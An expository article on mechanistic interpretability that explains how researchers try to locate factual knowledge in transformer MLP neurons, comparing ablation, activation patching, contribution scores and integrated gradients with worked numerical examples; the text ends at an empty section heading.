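# Locating factual knowledge in the MLP neurons of transformers

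## What would it mean to locate a fact in a neuron?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Such models complete many factual sentences correctly, although nobody wrote a table of facts into them. What they learn is stored in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these networks compute their outputs, have asked whether a particular fact is stored in particular weights. One candidate location is a single neuron in the feed-forward part of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download, with up to about 14 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

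### From the prompt to the answer

When a model receives the prompt "The mother of Demi Moore is named", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rarer name such as "Demi" may become two tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. Every later part of the network adds to this total.

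Each layer makes two additions. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "named" can receive something about Demi Moore and something about mothers. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, and also written FFN, for feed-forward network) then processes each position on its own, with no access to the others. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as a sum:

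$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $A_i^l$ is what attention adds and $F_i^l$ is what the MLP layer adds. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, "named", and computes its dot product with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit, an unnormalised score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has learned that Moore's mother was Virginia King, "Virginia" gets the highest probability.

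Experimenters often score only the first token of the answer, as Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) do in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. In the Demi Moore example, that token is "Virginia", also the name of an American state, so a neuron that makes that token more likely may have nothing to do with Demi Moore.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The MLP output is itself a sum, and this is what makes it possible to speak of one neuron's share. Write $x$ for the vector that enters the MLP layer at some position. Neuron $i$ has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both fixed after training. In the plain form of the layer,

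$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the neuron's input vector. Applying the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to this product gives the activation $a_i$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The neuron then adds its fixed output vector $v_i$, multiplied by $a_i$, to the residual stream, so only the scale of $v_i$ changes with the prompt.

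Newer models such as the Llama family use a gated form, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has a second input vector $g_i$. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as the same sum with a different activation:

$$a_i = (g_i \cdot x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gated activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector instead of adding one. The neuron's contribution is still one fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt.

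Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, has 352,256 of these neurons, with 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. Published counts differ because papers define neurons differently. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts each column of the three MLP weight matrices as a separate neuron, which gives 835,584 for Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers.

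### Where the idea of a memory came from

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but for some years most analysis focused on attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that the input vector $k_i$ in the formula above is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector $v_i$ is the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. The formula differs from that of an older design called a neural memory only in that the MLP layer does not normalise its activations to sum to one.

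They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters that had been trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. Every key had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while the upper layers had more keys for topics such as television shows.

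The values gave a weaker result. Geva and colleagues converted each output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word that actually followed in the passage that activated the key most. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance. The conversion also assumes that early layers represent tokens in the same way as the output does, which Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. A bigger problem for the idea that one neuron holds one fact is that in at least 68% of examples, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it.

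A second paper dropped the demand for an exact next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's push on the logit of a token $w$ into two factors:

$$a_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

where $e_w$ is the vocabulary vector of $w$. The factor in brackets is fixed, so one can rank all tokens by it without running a prompt. Annotators then looked for a common concept among the 30 top tokens of each output vector. One vector in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. Overall the annotators could assign 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, against 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

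Many neurons do favour recognisable groups of words, but this kind of readability is a loose test. Ye and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from neuron activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. The score was 0.827, compared with 0.798 for an untrained transformer with random weights. In their two papers, Geva and colleagues measured text patterns and word groups. They did not test facts about named people, so they did not show that a neuron stores, for example, who Demi Moore's mother is.

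### Facts as triples

To test that step, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Demi Moore, mother, Virginia King). A template for the relation turns the subject into a prompt, and the object is the correct answer. Three collections supply most of the triples.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) introduced PARAREL, a set of 328 prompt patterns for 38 relations that lets experimenters prompt a model for the same fact in several wordings. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2021), which coined the term "knowledge neurons", kept 34 of the relations and obtained 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

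*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset for testing whether a fact in a model can be overwritten. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), each of CounterFact's 21,919 records contains the true object, a false one for the edit to install, a paraphrase, and some neighbouring prompts that the edit should not affect.

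Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations. Of these, 26 are factual, with 9,696 examples. The largest are mother (994 examples), father (991) and sport position (952). Liu and colleagues count 25 relations in the same dataset and use the 12 with more than 300 facts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list all 26 factual relations in *Through a Compressed Lens*.

Researchers can locate a fact in a model only if the model has learned it, and many of these facts are obscure. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly named the mother of 39% of the subjects, and the 14-billion-parameter version 59%. Hernandez and colleagues evaluate only the triples that a model gets right, and Liu and colleagues drop the prompts that a model answers wrongly when they search for neurons. Their results therefore describe the facts a model recalls, which are probably the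 better-known ones.

A triple also has a direction. Meng and colleagues report that changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so altering both takes two edits. By the same logic, we could find where a model gets the name of Demi Moore's mother without finding where it gets the name of Virginia King's daughter.

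### Changing a neuron to see what happens

The formulas describe what a neuron adds. To learn what depends on it, researchers intervene in two basic ways while the model runs.

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with an uninformative value: zero, the neuron's average over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. Yu and Ananiadou picked ten MLP neurons for each of 3,141 questions, set their weights to zero in Llama-7B and ran the model again. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. The choice of replacement matters. Zero was an ordinary value in the ReLU model of Geva and colleagues, where half or more of a layer's neurons were at zero on a typical example. Exact zeros are rare in a gated layer, so setting thousands of neurons to zero may put the network in a state that no real text produces. A drop in accuracy could then reflect general damage,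 so careful studies also ablate an equal number of random neurons.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a chosen second run. Suppose the model also completes "The mother of Gwyneth Paltrow is named" correctly, with "Blythe". We can copy some activations from that run into the run on Demi Moore and check whether the answer moves from "Virginia" towards "Blythe". If it does, those activations carried something that distinguishes the two answers. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change, because it would hardly produce the right name for the other person. Hernandez and colleagues use the technique on whole vectors. They replace the vector for Miles Davis in the residual stream with an estimate of the one for Cat Stevens, and count a success if the model's predicted instrument changes from trumpet to guitar. Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues,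 is a form of patching in which the receiving run starts from a corrupted subject.

Both interventions let the outputs of later layers change, which can make a neuron look far more or far less important than its own addition to the stream. Suppose a model has two MLP layers, and consider only the last position. Neuron A, in the first layer, adds 0.5 to the logit of "Virginia" through its output vector. The same vector matches the input vector of neuron B in the second layer and raises B's activation from 0 to 2. Each unit of B's activation adds 1.5 to the logit, so B adds 3.

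A's direct effect, the part that reaches the output without passing through a later layer, is 0.5. If we set A to zero and recompute the second layer, B also drops to zero and the logit falls by 3.5, which is A's total effect. B's direct and total effects are both 3 because no layer comes after it. The direct effects add up to 3.5, which is what the two neurons together contribute to the logit. The total effects add up to 6.5 because they count B's contribution twice. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons like B value neurons, and neurons like A, which help activate them, query neurons.

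Ablating a neuron can also change the logit by less than the neuron's direct effect. Suppose A suppresses a neuron C, which takes the place of B. C is at zero while A is active and adds 0.5 to the logit when A is ablated. Ablating A then leaves the logit unchanged, although A's direct effect is still 0.5.

In a real model, the position where a neuron fires also matters. Only the vector at "named" feeds the output, so a neuron that fires at "Moore" has zero direct effect on the answer. It can affect the answer only through attention in later layers. A method that measures only direct effects will miss all such neurons, however much the answer depends on them.

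### Three things "located" can mean

When a paper reports that it has located a fact in a neuron, it may be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim is that the neuron's weights store the fact. On this claim, some neuron's input vector responds when the residual stream represents Demi Moore together with the idea of a mother, and its output vector pushes the prediction towards "Virginia". The weights are the same for every prompt, so erasing the neuron should remove the fact however the prompt is worded. It should also leave facts about other people's mothers intact.

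A weaker claim is that the neuron carries the fact on this prompt, meaning that its activation times its output vector adds information about the answer to the residual stream. A neuron can do this without storing anything about Demi Moore. If earlier layers have already written something like "Virginia" into the stream, a late neuron that responds to female first names, or to Virginia in particular, will amplify it. That neuron will score high on this prompt and equally high on a question about Virginia Woolf's first name.

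The remaining claim is that the neuron controls the answer, so that changing the neuron changes the answer. Ablation tests this directly, but a neuron can control an answer without storing the fact. For example, a neuron that registers "a person's name comes next" would control the answer to every question about mothers and fathers. Geva and colleagues give a clear case from outside factual recall in their 2022 paper. When they increased the activation of ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", the share of toxic completions on a set of difficult prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. They add that this doesn't change the information in the model, only how strongly it shows in the output.

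A neuron can also store a fact without controlling the model's answer. If two neurons each hold enough to produce "Virginia", ablating only one may not change the answer, as with A and C above.

Some papers treat evidence of control as evidence of storage. After ablating ten neurons, Yu and Ananiadou conclude that several neurons are "storing much important information". Their experiment supports only the claim that these neurons control the model's output on the prompts used to pick them. Showing storage would also require asking for the same facts in other words and checking that unrelated facts survive the ablation.

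## How does a contribution score credit a neuron or a layer?

Yu and Ananiadou used a contribution score to pick the ten neurons to ablate for each question. The score is how much a neuron's output raises the log-probability of the correct token when added to the residual stream. Its main advantage is that one run of the model provides everything needed to score all the neurons, whereas ablating each MLP neuron of Llama-7B separately would take more than 350,000 runs per prompt.

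### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A model computes probabilities only once, after its last layer. To score a neuron in layer 20, we need the probability of the answer just before and just after that neuron's output arrives. The usual solution, which researchers call the logit lens, is to treat the unfinished residual stream as if it were the finished one. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last position just before an MLP layer adds its output, and let $e_w$ be the vocabulary vector of token $w$. Then

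$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k \cdot x)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the Demi Moore prompt, this is the probability that "Virginia" would get if the model skipped everything that comes after $x$.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent tokens in the same way as the output does, an assumption Geva and colleagues called naive. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two open model families, BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, the same feature may take a different form in different layers. To address this, the paper trains a separate translation for each layer. The contribution score uses the lens without this translation, so a low score in an early layer could mean that the neuron does little for the answer, or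 that it writes something useful in a form that the vocabulary vectors don't match.

### The score for one neuron

Neuron $i$ adds its activation times its output vector, $a_i v_i$. Its contribution score for token $w$ is

$$C_i(w) = \log p(w \mid x + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

The logarithms are natural, so a neuron that doubles the probability of the answer scores 0.69. The stream $x$ includes the output of attention in the same layer, but not the outputs of the layer's other neurons. Each neuron is therefore scored as if it were the first in its layer to add its output to the stream.

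We can see what the formula rewards by writing $u_k = a_i\,(e_k \cdot v_i)$ for the neuron's push on the logit of token $k$. Substituting the softmax and cancelling terms gives

$$C_i(w) = u_w - \log \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, e^{u_k}$$

The first term is the push on the answer. The second is a kind of average of the pushes on all tokens, in which tokens that are already likely count for more. A neuron gets a positive score only if it pushes the answer harder than this average.

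Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 1, 2 and 0, and the first token is correct. Its probability is 0.245. A neuron that adds 1 to its logit raises the probability to 0.468, so the neuron's score is $\log(0.468/0.245) = 0.65$. If the correct token's logit had been 5 instead, adding 1 would have raised its probability from 0.946 to 0.980, for a score of 0.03. The neuron adds the same amount in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from the residual stream it is added to.

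| Starting logits | Push on the three logits | Probability of the first token | Contribution score | Push on the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.245 to 0.468 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 5, 2, 0 | +1, 0, 0 | 0.946 to 0.980 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | 0.245 to 0.422 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | +1, +1, +1 | 0.245 to 0.245 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 0 | +2, 0, 0 (two neurons) | 0.245 to 0.705 | 1.06 | 2 |

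### Direct logit attribution

The last column of the table shows a simpler measure, direct logit attribution, which keeps only the push on the answer's logit. To apply it in a real model, one has to deal with the normalisation step before the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does so by treating that step as a fixed rescaling. The attribution of an MLP layer's output $F^l$ is then

$$\frac{\gamma \odot F^l}{\mathrm{rms}(h^L)} \cdot e_w$$

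Here $h^L$ is the final residual stream, rms is the root mean square of its coordinates, and $\gamma$ is a fixed vector that scales each coordinate separately. Every component is divided by the same number, so the attributions of all the components and the initial token vector add up to the final logit.

The paper used this to study prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. When the model used the word anyway, the MLP layers raised the word's logit by 12.4 and attention lowered it by 0.8, a net increase of 11.6. When the model avoided the word, the MLP layers raised the logit by 9.7 and attention lowered it by 1.2, a net increase of 8.5.

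The drawback is that a token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own. In the table, a neuron that adds 1 to every logit gets an attribution of 1 although it changes no probability, and a neuron that lowers the strongest competing logit gets 0 although it makes the answer much more likely. One way to address this is to attribute the difference between two logits. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as its reason for working with logit differences.

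In *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared "Paris" with other cities as completions of "The capital of France is" in a 16-layer model. The gap between "Paris" and "London" came from attention, while most of the gap between "Paris" and "Bordeaux" came from MLP layers. The researchers concluded that the MLP layers supplied the idea of a capital or city and that attention extracted "Paris" from the vector for "France". One neuron had a high contribution score for "Paris", 0.439, because it promotes cities in general. On its own it would favour "London", which is near the top of its ranking of the vocabulary, some fifty places above "Paris".

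### From neurons to a whole layer

To score an MLP layer, we replace $a_i v_i$ in the formula with the layer's whole output. To score an attention layer, we use attention's output and take $x$ to be the stream before attention adds to it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) computes these layer scores before and after editing one of a model's facts, to find which layers the edit affected.

Layer scores add up exactly. Each layer starts from the stream that the previous one left behind, so the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is the log-probability of the answer at the end minus its log-probability at the start. Yu and Ananiadou report these sums for two models and six types of answer:

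| | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large, attention | 7.46 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 4.10 | 2.75 | 4.82 |
| GPT2-large, MLP | 0.63 | 1.89 | 1.67 | 3.51 | 4.70 | 2.81 |
| Llama-7B, attention | 6.28 | 5.03 | 6.42 | 3.81 | 2.22 | 5.10 |
| Llama-7B, MLP | 1.74 | 4.30 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.60 | 3.05 |

For languages in Llama-7B the total is 8.02, so the answer's probability typically grew about 3,000-fold between the first layer and the last. Attention gets most of the credit for languages and countries, and the MLP layers get most of it for numbers. Attention's share for languages doesn't show that attention layers store them, because attention copies information from earlier positions, where an MLP layer may have written it.

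Neuron scores don't add up in this way, because every neuron in a layer is scored from the same starting $x$. Two neurons that each add 1 to the first logit score 0.65 each, which sums to 1.30, but their joint score is only 1.06. Once the first neuron is included, the second adds only 0.41. The sum can also be too low. Suppose the starting logits are 0, 3 and 3, the first token is correct, and two neurons each subtract 3 from a different incorrect token's logit. Each neuron scores 0.62 on its own because the other incorrect token's logit is still 3, but their joint score is 2.62.

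Several papers nevertheless treat the scores as roughly additive. *ACE* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of the score, and *Back Attention* (2025) describes the total rise in log-probability as divisible among all the neurons. The evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who combined the neurons with positive scores in one MLP layer one by one, from the lowest score upwards, and compared the joint score with the sum of the separate scores. The joint score rose roughly linearly with the sum. That supports dividing a layer's credit among these neurons in proportion to their scores, but it doesn't show that the joint score equals the sum, and the test left out neurons with negative scores. A statement such as "this neuron supplied a quarter of the layer's contribution" is therefore an approximation at best.

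The same formula works for mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has several MLP blocks (experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) includes the router's weight for an expert in the score of each of that expert's neurons. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) also ranks expert neurons by their effect on the log-probability.

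### Comparing one layer with another

If a neuron slightly changes the answer's logit and no others, its score is approximately that change multiplied by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the answer. The multiplier is 0.755 when $p$ is 0.245, and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.946. When the answer's probability rises through the layers, a neuron in a later layer therefore gets a smaller score for the same change.

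Yu and Ananiadou measured this effect in Llama-7B. They divided the path from the initial to the final vector at the last position into 60 equal steps and computed the answer's probability at each step. The log-probability rose almost linearly for the first 40 steps and more slowly after that. The plain probability rose linearly over the last 20. A score based on the rise in plain probability therefore favours the end of the network, and the neurons it selected all lay in layers 23 to 31. The log-probability score selected neurons from layer 17 onwards. So the choice between two reasonable formulas changes where the important neurons seem to be. Yu and Ananiadou prefer the logarithm because it did better in their ablations, but they accept that it may undervalue the deepest layers.

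Normalisation complicates the comparison further. The model rescales its final vector before computing the logits, but the published formula for the score omits this step, so anyone computing the score has to choose how to rescale at intermediate layers. Suppose a neuron's output has a dot product of 10 with the answer's vector, ignoring $\gamma$. If we divide by the size of the stream at that layer, the neuron adds about 2 to the logit where the stream has a root mean square of 5, and about 0.5 where it has a root mean square of 20. Direct logit attribution divides by the size of the final stream, so it gives the same result in both cases. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so dividing by its local size gives earlier neurons more credit.

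Later layers also have an advantage unrelated to scaling. According to *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the neurons in that model whose output vectors lie closest to single vocabulary vectors are mostly in the later layers. Such neurons can raise one token's logit without raising many others. An early neuron whose output encodes that a person is an actress, but in a form that doesn't align with vocabulary vectors, will score near zero even if later layers depend on it heavily.

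It is safer to compare neurons in the same layer on the same prompt, because their outputs are added to the residual stream at the same point. Wang and colleagues compare each layer with itself before and after compressing the model by storing its weights with fewer bits. They use the score of the 300th-highest-scoring MLP neuron in the original model as a threshold, and count how many neurons in the compressed model exceed it. Even in this comparison, a neuron's score can fall when the neuron itself hasn't changed, because compression also changes the layers before it.

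### The test against seven other scores

Yu and Ananiadou tested their score on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA whose answers belong to the six types in the table above. They kept a sentence only if the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above every other token of its type. That left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 MLP neurons each, and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

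For each sentence, they used each of eight scores to pick ten MLP neurons, then zeroed each set in turn. They measured the drop in the correct token's probability, log-probability, and mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the token's rank, so a token in first place counts as 1 and a token in fourth place as 0.25.

| Score | Formula | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
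| Log-probability increase | $\log p(w \mid x + a_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid x)$ | Largest drop on all three measures |
| Log-probability of the output alone | $\log p(w \mid a_i v_i)$ | Smaller drop |
| Probability increase | $p(w \mid x + a_i v_i) - p(w \mid x)$ | Smaller drop |
| Size of the output vector | $\lVert v_i \rVert$ | Not useful |
| Size of the activation | $\lvert a_i \rvert$ | Not useful |
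| Rank of the answer in $v_i$ | $1/\mathrm{rank}(w)$ | Useful, but weaker than the version with activation |
| Activation times vector size | $\lvert a_i \rvert\,\lVert v_i \rVert$ | Not useful |
| Activation times rank | $\lvert a_i \rvert/\mathrm{rank}(w)$ | Good |

Removing ten neurons chosen by their log-probability increase lowered the average probability of the correct token in GPT2-large from 7.1% to 3.4%. In Llama-7B, it fell by a little more than half. GPT2-large has 184,320 MLP neurons, so the score clearly picks out unusual ones.

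Three of the seven alternative scores are easy to outperform because they don't depend on the answer. A neuron with a large activation, for example, may be promoting a different word. The stronger alternatives use the answer's rank or probability, and the contribution score's advantage over them may be small. In an earlier experiment on 1,000 sentences, Yu and colleagues picked ten neurons per layer and measured how much they jointly raised the log-probability. The neurons with the highest contribution scores raised it by 1.75, and those in which the answer ranked highest raised it by 1.73. The difference was this small even though the contribution score is built from the same quantity that the experiment measured. Neither paper compares the score with integrated gradients, which estimate a neuron's influence by following the model's gradients as the neuron's activation grows.

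Yu and Ananiadou also removed larger groups of neurons, including attention neurons. They count each column of an attention head's output matrix as a neuron. (A head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer.) Zeroing the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 MLP neurons for each sentence cut the probability of the correct token by 99.6% in Llama-7B and 99.2% in GPT2-large. Zeroing the same number of random neurons cut it by only 0.14%.

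Removing random neurons is a weak control because most neurons hardly affect the answer's logit. Removing neurons that score highly for some other answer would be more informative. Yu and Ananiadou ran this kind of control on whole attention heads. In Llama-7B, zeroing the top 1% of heads for one type of answer lowered the probability of answers of that type by 48.2%, and of unrelated types by 8.7%.

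The heads and some of the neurons seem to specialise in types of answer. On average, 14.1% of the top 300 value neurons (those that contribute directly to the answer) in Llama-7B, and 27.6% in GPT2-large, reappeared in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences of the same type. If a neuron helps with most questions about months, we learn little about a particular fact from its high score on one of them.

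### How query neurons get credit

In the plain form of the MLP layer, the activation of value neuron $j$ depends on the dot product $k_j \cdot x$. Because the stream $x$ is a sum of the initial token vector and all earlier additions at that position, the dot product splits into one term for each of them. Earlier neuron $i$ supplies the term

$$q_{ij} = a_i\,(k_j \cdot v_i)$$

Yu and Ananiadou use this term as a query score. They first use the contribution score to find the value neurons, then take the dot product between each value neuron's input vector and the output of every earlier neuron. The earlier neurons with the largest dot products are the query neurons. In the two-layer example of the previous section, neuron A has a query score of 2 for neuron B.

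Yu and colleagues give an example of how to pass a neuron's credit back to its inputs. A value neuron has a contribution score of 5 and an activation of 3, of which 2 came from the initial token vector and 1 from attention. Splitting the score in the same proportion gives the token vector 3.33 and attention 1.67.

When the value neuron belongs to an attention layer, its input comes from every position in the prompt. The query score is therefore a weighted sum over positions, so it can pick up an MLP neuron that fires at "Moore" and not at "named". On their project page, Yu and Ananiadou trace such a path for the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", which Llama-7B completes with "basketball". The tokenizer splits the surname into "Dun" and "can". An MLP neuron in layer 5 fires at "can". After an attention head transforms its output, the neuron's top tokens include "basketball" and "NBA".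 This neuron helps activate an attention neuron in layer 15 that promotes "basketball" at the last position. The attention neuron in turn helps activate an MLP neuron in layer 22, whose top tokens include "basketball", "jazz" and "rock". Yu and Ananiadou think earlier attention layers had probably already combined "Tim" and "Dun" at "can", but they did not check this.

In a larger test, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons in the shallow layers for each sentence. The probability of the correct token fell by about 95% in both models, and in Llama-7B the drop ranged from 92% for languages to 98% for countries and months. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%. The answers therefore depend on the selected neurons, but other predictions may depend on them just as much. The query score grows with a neuron's activation, so it tends to select neurons that add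 a lot to the residual stream, and removing 1,000 of those from the early layers could disrupt almost any prediction. Yu and Ananiadou also found that few of the query neurons had top tokens related to the answer.

The query score is less exact than the contribution score. It ignores the nonlinear function that turns the match into an activation, on the assumption that the function rarely changes which inputs matter most. In a gated model such as Llama-7B, the activation is a product of two matches, and a dot product with one input vector covers only one of them. The query score is also less exact for attention, because an early neuron can change which positions a head attends to as well as what the head copies from them.

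### Effects that pass through later layers

The contribution score measures only a neuron's direct effect at the last position, so it gives no credit to a neuron that fires at "Moore". In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "locality bias" for judging a neuron only where it fires. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 web documents and used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the logit of each next token. In the first layer, the largest contributor was at an earlier position more than half of the time, and this happened less often in later layers.

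Neurons at the last position can also act through later layers. On the prompt about the capital of France, Yu and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring MLP neurons in each layer and found that between 25% and 85% of them, depending on the layer, were among the 20 strongest queries for some later MLP layer. The group includes neurons with negative contribution scores, so a neuron can lower the answer's probability at its own layer and still help activate a later neuron that raises it. Conversely, if a later layer cancels a high-scoring neuron's output, the neuron keeps its score even though it contributes nothing to the final answer.

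Ablation includes these later effects, so it measures a different quantity, but papers sometimes use one name for both. *NEAT* (2025) uses log-probability increase as a baseline, but defines it as the drop in log-probability when the neuron is ablated. For neuron A in the two-layer example, the original formula counts a push of 0.5 on the answer's logit, while the ablation version counts a loss of 3.5.

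## How do gradient methods pick out knowledge neurons?

Gradients can estimate the effects neurons have through later layers without running the model separately for each neuron. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as we slightly vary that neuron's activation. A single backward pass, the computation used to adjust weights in training, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Dai and colleagues used gradients to find their knowledge neurons.

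### Why a single gradient misleads

Suppose the probability of the correct answer depends on one neuron's activation $w$ as follows:

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-4)}}$$

On our prompt, the neuron's activation is 4, which gives a probability of 0.982 and a gradient of 0.035. A common way to estimate the neuron's contribution is to multiply the gradient by the activation, which gives 0.14. But at an activation of 0 the probability is only 0.018, so the neuron raised it by 0.96. The gradient is small because the probability is already close to 1, so a little more activation barely raises it.

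Image classifiers have the same problem, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls saturation. As one gradually blends a baseline image into the real one, the network's output for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so the gradient is close to zero at the real image.

Integrated gradients get around this by adding up the gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the real value. For neuron $i$ with activation $\bar w_i$, Dai and colleagues define the attribution score as

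$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ scales the activation from zero up to its real value. A computer can't take the integral exactly, so they replace it with a sum over $m = 20$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) \approx \frac{\bar w_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w_i\right)}{\partial w_i}$$

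In the example above, five steps are already enough:

| Activation | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| 1.6 | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| 2.4 | 0.690 | 0.428 |
| 3.2 | 0.917 | 0.153 |
| 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.035 |

The gradients add up to about 1.2, and multiplying by $4/5$ gives 0.96, the right answer to two decimals.

Not every neuron saturates like this. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) varied neuron activations from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2, on 1,000 factual prompts per model, and found that the output changes roughly linearly within a limited range. Where the change is roughly linear, the gradient is about the same along the whole path, so computing it once would be enough.

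### One neuron at a time or a whole layer?

As written, the formula changes one neuron and leaves the rest of its layer alone. Integrating the rate of change of $P$ from 0 to $\bar w_i$ then gives $P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability falls when we set the neuron to zero and recompute the later layers. The attribution score would therefore be the same as an ablation result but take more computation, because it would use twenty gradients to approximate what a single run with the neuron at zero gives exactly.

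The running time that Dai and colleagues report suggests that they scaled all the neurons of a layer together, rather than each neuron separately. Their model, BERT-base, has 36,864 MLP neurons, and finding the knowledge neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average. Scaling each neuron separately would have taken about 6.6 million runs of the model, or half a million per second, far more than their graphics cards could handle. Scaling a layer at a time would have taken only 2,160 runs, or about 160 per second, which is realistic. It is also the usual form of integrated gradients. The forum post *Interpretability*, for example, defends a method that moves a layer's whole activation vector away from the baseline.

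The two versions can give very different scores. Take two neurons, both with an activation of 4, and let the probability depend on their sum:

| How the neurons combine | Exponent in $P = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ | Score of each, scaled alone | Score of each, scaled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | $z = 2w_1 + 2w_2 - 4$ | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Both are needed | $z = 2w_1 + 2w_2 - 12$ | 0.96 | 0.49 |

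When either neuron is enough to produce the answer, ablating one of them does almost nothing, and a neuron scaled alone gets a score near zero. Scaling both together splits the whole rise evenly between them. The joint scores in a layer add up to the effect of zeroing the entire layer, whereas the separate scores add up to 0.04 when either neuron is enough and 1.93 when both are needed. But a joint score of 0.49 can belong to a neuron whose removal changes almost nothing or to one whose removal destroys the answer.

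In either version, the later layers respond to the change, so the attribution score includes indirect effects that the log-probability score leaves out. But Dai and colleagues score only the neurons at the position where the answer goes, so their method also misses a neuron that fires at "Moore".

### From scores to four neurons

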